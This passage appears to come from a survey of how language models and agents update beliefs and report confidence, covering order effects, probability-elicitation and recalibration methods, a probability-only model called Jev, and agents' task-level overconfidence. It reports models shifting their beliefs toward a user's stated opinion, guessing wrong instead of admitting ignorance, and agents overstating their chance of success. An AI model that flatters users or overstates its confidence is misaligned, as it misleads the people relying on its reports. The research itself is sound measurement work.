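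In a second task, the models had to work out which of four types of viewer was rating films, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The equivalent for an agent would be to recognise that a test is unreliable and still give its results full weight.

### The cost of depending on order

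Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that the order of examples affects a model's predictions and asked how much this matters. A model can be Bayesian on average across orders without being Bayesian for any particular order. For example, suppose the correct probability is 0.5, but a model gives 0.4 when the examples come in one order and 0.6 when they come in another. Each answer has an expected log-loss 0.029 bits higher than the correct one, but their average is correct and has no excess loss.

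After 256 zeros and ones, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. Averaging over different orders reduced the extra loss to about a tenth of that. But with so many examples, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer, so the comparison with four examples is more informative. With four, the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequency, which gives a probability of zero to anything not yet seen.

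An error in a probability estimate can change a decision even if it adds little to the average loss. If the correct probability that a patch works is 0.70 and the model's estimate is 0.62, the extra loss is only 0.020 bits. But the threshold for submitting in the patch example is 2/3, so the agent would hand over a patch that it should submit.

Order mattered more in a task closer to an agent's work. Chlon and colleagues took 3,059 questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, and shuffled the passages within limits. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging over the orders cut the log-loss as much as raising the probability of each correct token by about 11% would. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent increase was about 1%.

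### Exact updating in small networks

The closest matches to Bayes' rule come from networks trained on the same kind of problem used to test them. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained networks with about 2.7 million parameters. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models. In one task, a hidden rule paired each of 20 symbols with a different partner, and the network saw the pairs one at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, too many for the network to have memorised. The correct prediction for a new symbol gives equal probability to each partner not yet used. The network's uncertainty, measured as entropy, differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits.

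In another task, the network had to track a hidden state that changed at random, given the probabilities of each change and each observation. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences as long as those in training, and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A network of similar size without attention, which transformers use to retrieve earlier items, was off by about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

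Agarwal and colleagues also restate a standard theorem that explains why this can happen. Of all possible predictors, the Bayesian one whose prior matches the distribution of training problems has the lowest expected log-loss on those problems. This predictor is therefore the target of training, but the theorem does not guarantee that a particular network will reach it.

### Why the results differ

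| Study | Task | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Continue a sequence, including the model's own output | No detectable difference from a Bayesian | Many failures, especially over long sequences |
| Gupta and colleagues | Predict a coin that changes halfway | A good fit to Bayes' rule with adjustable forgetting | Good fit, often with strong forgetting |
| Samanta and colleagues | Predict a fixed coin turn by turn | Closeness to the exact posterior | Right direction, wrong amount |
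| Chlon and colleagues | Predict the next symbol | Low extra loss | Low after many examples |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Solve new problems of the kind used in training | A match at every step | Near-exact match |

A model could meet the standard used by Chlon and colleagues but fail the one used by Falck and colleagues, because small, consistent errors have little effect on the first but become detectable under the second with enough samples. Gupta and colleagues allowed each model its own rate of forgetting, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

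Agarwal and colleagues' networks learned from problems with the same prior as the test, whereas a general language model learns from text that people wrote, in which coin flips need not be fair or independent. A perfect Bayesian predictor of such text might start with a bias towards heads and use the order of the flips. The failures therefore do not rule out Xie and colleagues' broader idea that models infer what kind of document they are reading, but they show that a user who knows order is irrelevant cannot assume the model will ignore it.

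### Opinions as evidence

An agent may also read the opinions of people and other agents. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give a user's opinion too much weight when predicting how conversations will end, judging whether actions are moral and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so they used each model's own probabilities as the reference. They asked the model for its prior and for the likelihood of the evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, then used Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior and compared it with the one the model stated.

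Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral-7B. Such a gap violates the probability axioms and allows a Dutch book. If the evidence has a probability of 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the betting method described earlier guarantees a profit of $0.10 (0.5 × 0.2) on a $1 ticket.

Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion to the prompts, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. The third-party version is a control, because anyone's opinion may contain some information. Attributing the opinion to the user instead would move a belief of 0.50 to about 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.76 for Llama-3.2-1B. The larger shifts are hard to defend as reasonable, since nothing in the prompts indicated that the user was better informed than the third party.

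The effect on Bayesian error is harder to interpret. Atwell and colleagues found that user opinions generally increased the error when a model's belief was already too high and reduced it when the belief was too low. But they had selected cases in which the opinion raised the belief, and raising a belief that is already too high must increase the error. The increase they found therefore follows from how they selected the cases.

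### Choices that no probability can justify

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), whom Gupta and colleagues cite, found that language models make errors in judging probabilities similar to people's. A model's choices can also be inconsistent, even if it never states a probability. Suppose the loss is 6 for wrongly accepting a patch and 4 for wrongly rejecting one, and the model accepts. When the two losses are swapped, it rejects the same patch. Accepting makes sense in the first case only if the patch has at least a 0.6 chance of being correct, and rejecting makes sense in the second only if that chance is at most 0.4. The two choices give a total loss of 6 whether or not the patch is correct, while the opposite choices would have given a total loss of 4.

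*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) looked for such reversals with nine pairs of costs, and included newer models than the other studies in this section. GPT-5.5 had no reversals with a medium amount of reasoning. Without reasoning, it had them in 10% to 18% of cases, depending on task difficulty. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had them in 29% to 56%.

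Sun and colleagues showed models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, then asked separately for a probability and a decision about a new case. They split the avoidable loss into two parts. The belief part is the loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the correct one. The choice part is the additional loss from the model's actual decision, and it is negative if that decision was better than the one the stated probability implied.

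With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no costly errors when they used reasoning. The table shows average results with five features, as fractions of the largest possible cost. The last column uses a different definition of the correct probability.

| Model | Total | Belief part | Choice part | Total, other definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
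| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.113 |

Reasoning barely changed the belief part for GPT-5.5 but greatly reduced the choice part. When Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the best action with reasoning and did so 87% to 90% of the time without it.

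The best models' results change in the last column, which bases the correct probability only on past cases with exactly the same active features. Sun and colleagues generated the outcomes so that only the number of active features mattered, but they did not tell the models this. Suppose the new case has two active features, and 30 of the 50 past cases with two active features had a positive outcome. The correct probability is then 0.6 under the rule that generated the data. But if only five of those cases had the same two features active, and four of the five were positive, the closest matches suggest 0.8. Under this second definition, the avoidable cost for GPT-5.5 with reasoning falls to roughly zero, so its apparent errors came mostly from a different assumption about which past cases were relevant. A Bayesian who did not know the rule would give some weight to both possibilities, so neither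 definition is clearly the right one.

### Reading tool output

This problem is worse for an agent reading an error log. The likelihood of free text is so hard to estimate that there is no agreed posterior to compare with the agent's belief. A model that succeeds with coins and tables can do the calculation when the prompt contains the numbers, but it may still be unable to judge how strongly a log supports a hypothesis.

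Some of these tests also work without an agreed posterior. A developer can copy an agent's state just before it sees a test result, show one copy a pass and the other a fail, and compare their beliefs. If the belief rises in both copies, the agent is not updating as a Bayesian would, whatever the test's reliability. The developer can also ask the agent beforehand how likely a pass is and check the martingale law, which requires the probability-weighted average of the updated beliefs to equal the current belief. If an agent at 0.6 expects a pass with probability 0.62 and would move to 0.9 after a pass and 0.5 after a fail, that average is about 0.75 instead of 0.6, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

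Another approach is to change something that should not affect the answer. Samanta and colleagues did this with medical cases, rewriting the same symptoms in the words of an anxious patient or of one who played them down. Models assessed urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read it. This is a concern for agents because their own messages stay in the prompt. A developer could run a similar test by having a terse tool and a wordy one report the same failure.

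Changing the order of evidence requires more care. Two search results may be interchangeable, but a test failure before an edit means something different from one after it. Chlon and colleagues found that when order was irrelevant, removing most position information from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the variation in its predictions across orders by a factor of about 21. When the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the log-loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

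An agent could pass all these checks and still be wrong about how reliable its tools are, because coherence does not guarantee calibration. A developer can detect such errors only with a record of which patches later worked.

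## Ways of getting a probability out of a language model

To compare an agent's confidence with its results, a developer needs a probability for each case, and a language model does not supply one by default. Researchers mostly use five methods to get one, which differ in what access to the model they need and how much computation they add to each answer.

| Method | Access | Added cost per answer |
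|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Probabilities of possible next tokens | None, or one short query |
| Verbalised confidence | Text output | One short query |
| Agreement among samples | Text output | Often ten or more further answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Text output | The same |
| Probe | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | Almost none after training |

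### Word probabilities and stated confidence

Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an answer mostly measures how predictable the wording is. One solution is to make the answer a single token. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gave each possible answer a code such as A or B, ran the model once, and rescaled the probabilities of the codes to sum to 1. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the codes had a median of 99.7% of the probability before rescaling, so rescaling discarded little.

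For open-ended questions, the developer can let the model write an answer and then ask it whether that answer is true. The confidence, known as P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.63 and "False" has 0.27, the confidence is 0.7.

However, the next token can be a poor guide to the model's judgement. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The first token of the reply favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

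To get a verbalised confidence, the developer asks the model how likely its answer is to be right and reads the number from the reply. This needs no access to token probabilities. The numbers tend to be round and extreme. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B state its probabilities, 960 replies contained only eight different values, and 70% of the replies gave either 0.95 or 0.05. Many cases therefore share the same number, and a controller can't use it to rank them.

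The two methods also biased the same model's probabilities in opposite directions. The probability that a label applied and the probability that it did not should sum to 1, but the average sum was 0.74 when they were read from the first token and 1.05 when the model stated them.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A developer can also ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the answers agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used a version called SliCK. They drew 16 answers, had a language model group those with the same meaning, and used each group's share of the 16 as the confidence in that answer.

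Using the agreement between sampled answers as a probability treats variation between samples as uncertainty about the world. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in 16 samples out of 16. The developer can also increase agreement just by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the whole spread of answers. Suppose an agent asks a model ten times which file sets a timeout:

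| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
| "config.py" | 3 |
| "It's in config.py" | 2 |
| "The timeout is set in config.py" | 2 |
| "settings.py" | 2 |
| "In settings.py" | 1 |

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each answer's share of the samples. The entropy over the five wordings is 2.25 bits, which suggests high uncertainty, but the semantic entropy is only 0.88 bits because the answers name just two files, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If each wording had named a different file, the semantic entropy would also have been 2.25 bits.

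Entropy also accounts for the less common answers. If config.py still had a share of 0.7 but three other files had 0.1 each, agreement on the top answer would be the same, but semantic entropy would rise to 1.36 bits. Entropy is a score, not a probability, so a controller needs past outcomes to convert it into a chance of being right. The score also depends on which answers are grouped together, and whether "settings.py" and "app/settings.py" count as the same answer depends on the project.

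### Probes

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To train a probe, a researcher collects the activations h for many answers already marked right or wrong, then fits weights w and a constant b:

confidence = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probe needs only one small calculation for each new answer. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe can also be trained without labels, by requiring its probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy that requirement, so their method also rewards probabilities near 0 or 1.

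A probe may learn a feature that only correlates with correctness in its training data, such as the subject of the question. It can then fail when the agent moves to a different kind of task, and its output would not show the failure.

### Recalibration

Whatever the method, the numbers may be consistently too high or too low. With a set of labelled outcomes, a developer can fit a correction. Platt scaling uses two constants, a and b, chosen to minimise log-loss on the labelled cases:

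corrected c = σ(a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Temperature scaling uses one constant, T. For a yes-or-no question it is the same formula with a = 1/T and b = 0, so a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. (This T is separate from the temperature used in sampling.)

One agent in the earlier example gave 0.99 to a group of patches that were correct 90% of the time, and 0.8 to a group that were correct 30% of the time. Platt scaling with a = 0.95 and b = −2.16 turns these numbers into 0.9 and 0.3. Temperature scaling can't lower 0.8 to 0.3, because it never moves a probability across 0.5.

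As long as a is positive, both corrections keep the patches in the same order of confidence, including ties. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays at 0.81. With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how cases are ordered by confidence, but it never changes which option is most probable in each case.

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested recalibration on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev estimated the probability that each of a set of Texas police crash reports mentioned factors such as fatigue or phone use. Its probabilities averaged 4.8%, but the factors were present only 2.7% of the time. Using 2,416 human judgements, they fitted Platt scaling on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.023 to 0.007.

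Recalibration did not help with vehicle defects, where Jev's ranking was weak. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev caught 54% of the reports in which people had found a defect. Tuning the threshold on half of the data did not improve results on the other half, and Platt scaling slightly increased the calibration error.

A small company test suggests that temperature scaling may need few labels. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) reduced the median ECE from 0.092 to 0.059 by fitting a temperature on 50 labelled messages, and to 0.058 by using 400. Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0 unchanged, so it could not correct the zeros that Jev had given the right category in 6.2% of messages.

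### Self-knowledge and preference training

In the first large study of these methods, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that P(True) worked on many open-ended tasks. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. These predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

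OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was less well calibrated after training on human preferences. A plausible reason is that the first stage of training minimises log-loss on text, which is lowest when the model gives each next token its true probability, whereas preference training rewards answers that people like. If people prefer one answer to another, the model gains by producing it nearly every time, even if it is only 70% likely to be right.

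Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the probabilities preference-trained models stated were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. This finding helped make verbalised confidence popular, although Xiong and colleagues found in the same year that it tends to be too high.

More recent evidence suggests that preference training can make a model's confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which recalibration cannot repair. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia had trained further on preferences, and measured confidence by agreement among samples. Calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC, which measures the ranking, fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than guessing. The comparison used only 200 questions per task, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

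### How the methods compare

Matta and colleagues also compared three of the methods on 1,500 short factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Their measure of calibration error is similar to ECE but gives large gaps more weight.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

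When asked directly, the model was nearly certain of almost everything, including answers that contradicted one another. Its stated confidences in the different answers to a question should have summed to 1, but the sums were off by 5.1 on average. Confidences based on agreement sum to 1 automatically, but they were also logically inconsistent. For questions that required two facts, Matta and colleagues also supplied the first fact and asked only for the second. This shorter question can't be harder, but the model was less confident on it in 31% of cases.

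Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than this. In the crash-report study, Rafe and Das asked two leading language models for probabilities and compared them with Jev's. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECE of 0.003, against 0.023 for Jev and 0.028 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude matched the human labels best of the three but was the worst calibrated. All three ECEs look small partly because the factors were rare.

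The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show which method is best. They do show that a developer can't assume a method will perform as well on one model as it did on another.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Current models also differ greatly in how often they admit to not knowing an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for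 Gemini 4 Argon.

This rate does not measure calibration, because it uses no stated probabilities and depends on when the model chooses to answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of its answers to 60 questions and 20% sure of its answers to another 40. If it answers everything, it gets 62 right and 38 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and the rate falls to 13% (6 of the 46 questions it didn't answer correctly), even though its probabilities are the same.

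The rate still matters for an agent, because the controller can run a search if the model declines to answer, but a wrong guess may pass unnoticed into the next step.

### A model built to return probabilities

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, is the first of what researchers call typed-decision models, or "System One" models. A developer sends it a description of a situation and one or more questions. It returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, for each of up to 255 options, or for each level on a scale, and never writes text. TypeSafe describes the probabilities as calibrated, but Rafe and Das found that the company had published no measurements of their calibration. The model's design and training data are secret.

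Jev's probabilities do not obey the probability axioms. Li and colleagues asked it for the probability that a label applied and the probability that it did not, and the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeated requests would account for only 0.013. Qwen3.8-27B did worse, with an average difference of 0.122 for stated probabilities and 0.293 for probabilities taken from the first token. When Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. That is enough for a Dutch book, a set of bets that Jev would accept at its own probabilities but that would be certain to lose money overall.

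Putting the three labels in one multiple-choice question makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it can make them less accurate. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) gave Jev 92 problems, in 365 versions, that either stated the probability of an event or supplied the numbers to calculate it. The probabilities from Jev's yes-or-no answers were off by 0.082 on average. When Jev had to choose between "True" and "False", the average error was 0.236, largely because it gave "True" a very high probability whenever the correct figure was above one half.

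Multiple-choice answers look much better on ordinary datasets. Deußer and colleagues found a median ECE of 0.028 across 22 of them. Most questions in such datasets have one clear answer, so a model that exaggerates a moderate probability loses little. Calibration still varied greatly by task:

| Task | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen3.8-27B's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a text's language | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
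| Answer exam questions (MMLU) | 91.8% | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Sort bank customers' messages into 77 types | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another, mostly in African languages | 64.0% | 0.165 | 0.142 |
| Name the emotion in a short message | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 |

Jev was least well calibrated where it was least accurate, although some of its apparent errors on emotions come from unreliable labels. Across 33 datasets, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.075, so the general model was about as well calibrated as the specialised one when researchers could read its option probabilities directly.

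Changing the decision threshold can help on one task but not on another with a similar calibration error. In detecting prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, Jev had an ECE of 0.236 and caught only half of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.982, so a lower threshold would catch many more attacks with few false alarms. In judging whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void, Jev had an ECE of 0.264 and an AUROC of only 0.784. Deußer and colleagues tried other thresholds on this task and found none better than 0.5.

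Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found in *TypedBench* that even the direction of the error changes from one question to another. Jev was underconfident on questions about support tickets and phishing emails, but overconfident when identifying the intent behind possibly harmful requests. They concluded that developers need a separate correction for each question. When they removed a fact from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89.

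Such errors can make using the probabilities worse than ignoring them. The phishing test treated a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the best rule was to flag any email with more than a 1 in 21, or 4.8%, chance of being an attack. Jev gave almost every legitimate email a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of them legitimate. In setting ticket priorities, where ranking a ticket too low was twice as bad as ranking it too high, choosing the level with the lowest expected loss doubled Jev's losses compared with taking its top answer. For a less accurate open model, the same rule cut losses by 44%. Sharma and colleagues did not recalibrate the probabilities before applying these rules, so the results are evidence against using the raw probabilities, not against minimizing expected loss.

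### From answers to actions

Researchers developed these methods mainly for single answers, but an agent also has to judge actions. Lin and colleagues point out that unreliable tools and changing environments add uncertainty that we cannot measure by examining the model.

Semantic entropy is also misleading if the groups reflect how commands are worded instead of what they do. Suppose a coding agent samples its next command ten times and gets "git push" six times and "git push --force" four times. Both upload its changes, so a judge that compares wording might group them together, giving full agreement and zero entropy. But the forced version can overwrite other people's work. Grouping the commands by consequence gives an agreement of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The judge could also wrongly separate "pytest" and "python -m pytest", which look different but usually run the same tests.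 The controller may have to try commands on a copy of the project to learn which are equivalent.

Deußer and colleagues found that stating the consequences of each option can matter a great deal. They had Jev choose every move in several games. In one, a player crosses a frozen lake full of holes and may slip sideways on any move. The safest move was often away from the goal, but Jev headed towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions. Its average confidence was 0.70 when it chose the best move and 0.69 when it did not. The problem largely disappeared when each option listed the squares where the player might land. In blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best action, Jev was right in 99.9% of the decisions in which its confidence was at least 0.9.

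What counts as a correct action is also less clear. In a game of household tasks, Jev's average confidence was 0.43, but it matched the reference player's action only 18% of the time. Part of that gap is overconfidence, and part arises because the reference player searched in a fixed order when other orders would have worked as well.

The two kinds of push also need different confidence thresholds, even if the probabilities are accurate. A confidence of 0.9 may be enough for an ordinary push, which the agent can usually reverse, but far too low for a forced push that could destroy the only copy of a colleague's work.

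## How well agents predict success over a whole task

A controller that decides whether to continue, ask for help or stop needs the probability that the agent will finish the whole task, which may take hundreds of steps. Multiplying the agent's stated confidence in each step can give the wrong probability, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated on every step.

### From single steps to a whole run

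Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a hidden coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. An agent that gives each step a 0.5 chance of success is calibrated. The product of its estimates is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the estimates are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

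For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the answer depends on the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their correlation ρ is 0.5, the chance of completing both is 0.855, compared with 0.81 from multiplying the two rates. A positive correlation is plausible, since an agent that misreads a request may get several steps wrong as a result. With two steps at 0.9, the product is always close to the true figure, which must be between 0.8 and 0.9. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is 0.36, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

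Multiplication does work if each factor takes the earlier steps into account. Let λₜ be the chance of failing at step t, given no failure so far. Then, for a task of T steps:

P(task succeeds) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T)

In the two-step example, λ₁ is 0.1. Once the first step has succeeded, the second succeeds with probability 0.855 / 0.9, or 0.95, so λ₂ is 0.05. λ is harder to estimate for late steps because fewer runs reach them. If λ is 0.02 at every step, only 36% of runs get through 50 steps without a failure. A developer with 100 recorded runs would have about 37 that reached step 50 and could be used to estimate λ₅₀.

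Both formulas assume that one failed step ruins the task, but agents can often retry. Lin and colleagues examined this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where a planning program can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as a success if it did not take the agent further away. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step success rates over the first 20 steps was 0.49, while the actual chance of taking those steps without a backward one was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

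The agent made its first error about a third of the way through, on average, and its stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86. In 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but it completed the task in only 10% of them. Lin and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the steps the agent spent undoing the error, since it had only 50 steps in total.

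Overconfidence in single steps may distort the product of the steps' probabilities more than correlation between steps does. When a model answered chains of four maths questions in one conversation, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence moved the product by 0.47 and correlation by only 0.05. Even small errors matter over many steps. If an agent states 0.95 for each of ten independent steps but succeeds at 90% of them, multiplying its estimates gives a 60% chance of finishing, when the real chance is 35%.

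### Before, during and after the work

A more direct approach is to ask for the probability that the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models wrote patches. For each patch, a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

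The assessing agent gave its estimate before the work began, at three points during the work and after seeing the finished patch. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates, some of them calculated from the reported gap between estimate and success rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
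|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

With the payoffs of the earlier patch example, a developer who believed the 73% would expect to gain 1.9 per patch by submitting everything GPT-5.2-Codex wrote, but would actually lose 9.5.

The estimates also did little to separate good patches from bad ones. Estimates made before the work had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Those made after it had AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, so all three models did slightly worse with more information. The differences are not statistically significant. Claude's 95% interval, for example, runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

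Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing a neat patch, the assessor gave 82%, but the patch failed.

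Confidence usually fell during the work, but by almost the same amount in successful and failed runs. Claude's estimate fell in 97% of runs, and the drop was slightly larger in the successful ones. A controller that stopped a run whenever confidence fell would have stopped nearly every run. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 10 percentage points below its success rate, so it was underconfident at that stage, although it was overconfident at another point in the task.

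Telling the assessor to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the price of an assessment, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for patches that worked (0.11) and patches that did not (0.12), so looking for bugs did not help it tell them apart. Platt scaling, which fits two constants to past outcomes, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without a second review. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on the patches that failed, which suggests the assessor found real faults, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

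The ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because forecasting GPT's overall success rate of 35% for every patch would give an ECE of zero. That constant forecast would also have a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than the 0.31 scored by the best of GPT's estimates from before or after the work. For the other two models too, forecasting the model's overall success rate every time would have been more accurate than the model's own estimates, even those made after inspecting the code.

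Asking several models does not solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### How confidence changes from step to step

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their own chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before giving an estimate.

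Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, as measured by AUROC. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so greater capability does not guarantee better self-assessment.

Another experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems than SWE-bench Pro. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on them with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, and again after submitting its answer, the model estimated its chance of succeeding at the task. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task.

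Most models' estimates of success did not improve as they worked through a task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In four of the ten models, the final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed, which narrowed the gap between the two again. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the loss when they reviewed their submitted answer.

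Models that reasoned before each step did no better than models that did not. In a separate experiment, several models became less overconfident after seeing their own results, including their failures.

Confidence fell during the work in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, but rose for the Sonnet models in the study by Barkan and colleagues. The difference may come from which agent makes the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to check another agent's unfinished work for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. The two studies also used different models and tasks. In both, changes in confidence during a run predicted its outcome poorly.

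### Comparison with a step counter

A long run is often a sign of trouble, so the number of steps alone can predict failure to some extent. Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these probabilities with a baseline, a simple statistical model that predicted success from the step number alone and was fitted to the outcomes of other runs.

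The experiments used ALFWorld and HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The calibration error in the table is like ECE but covers the estimates from every step of a run.

| Task and model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
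| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

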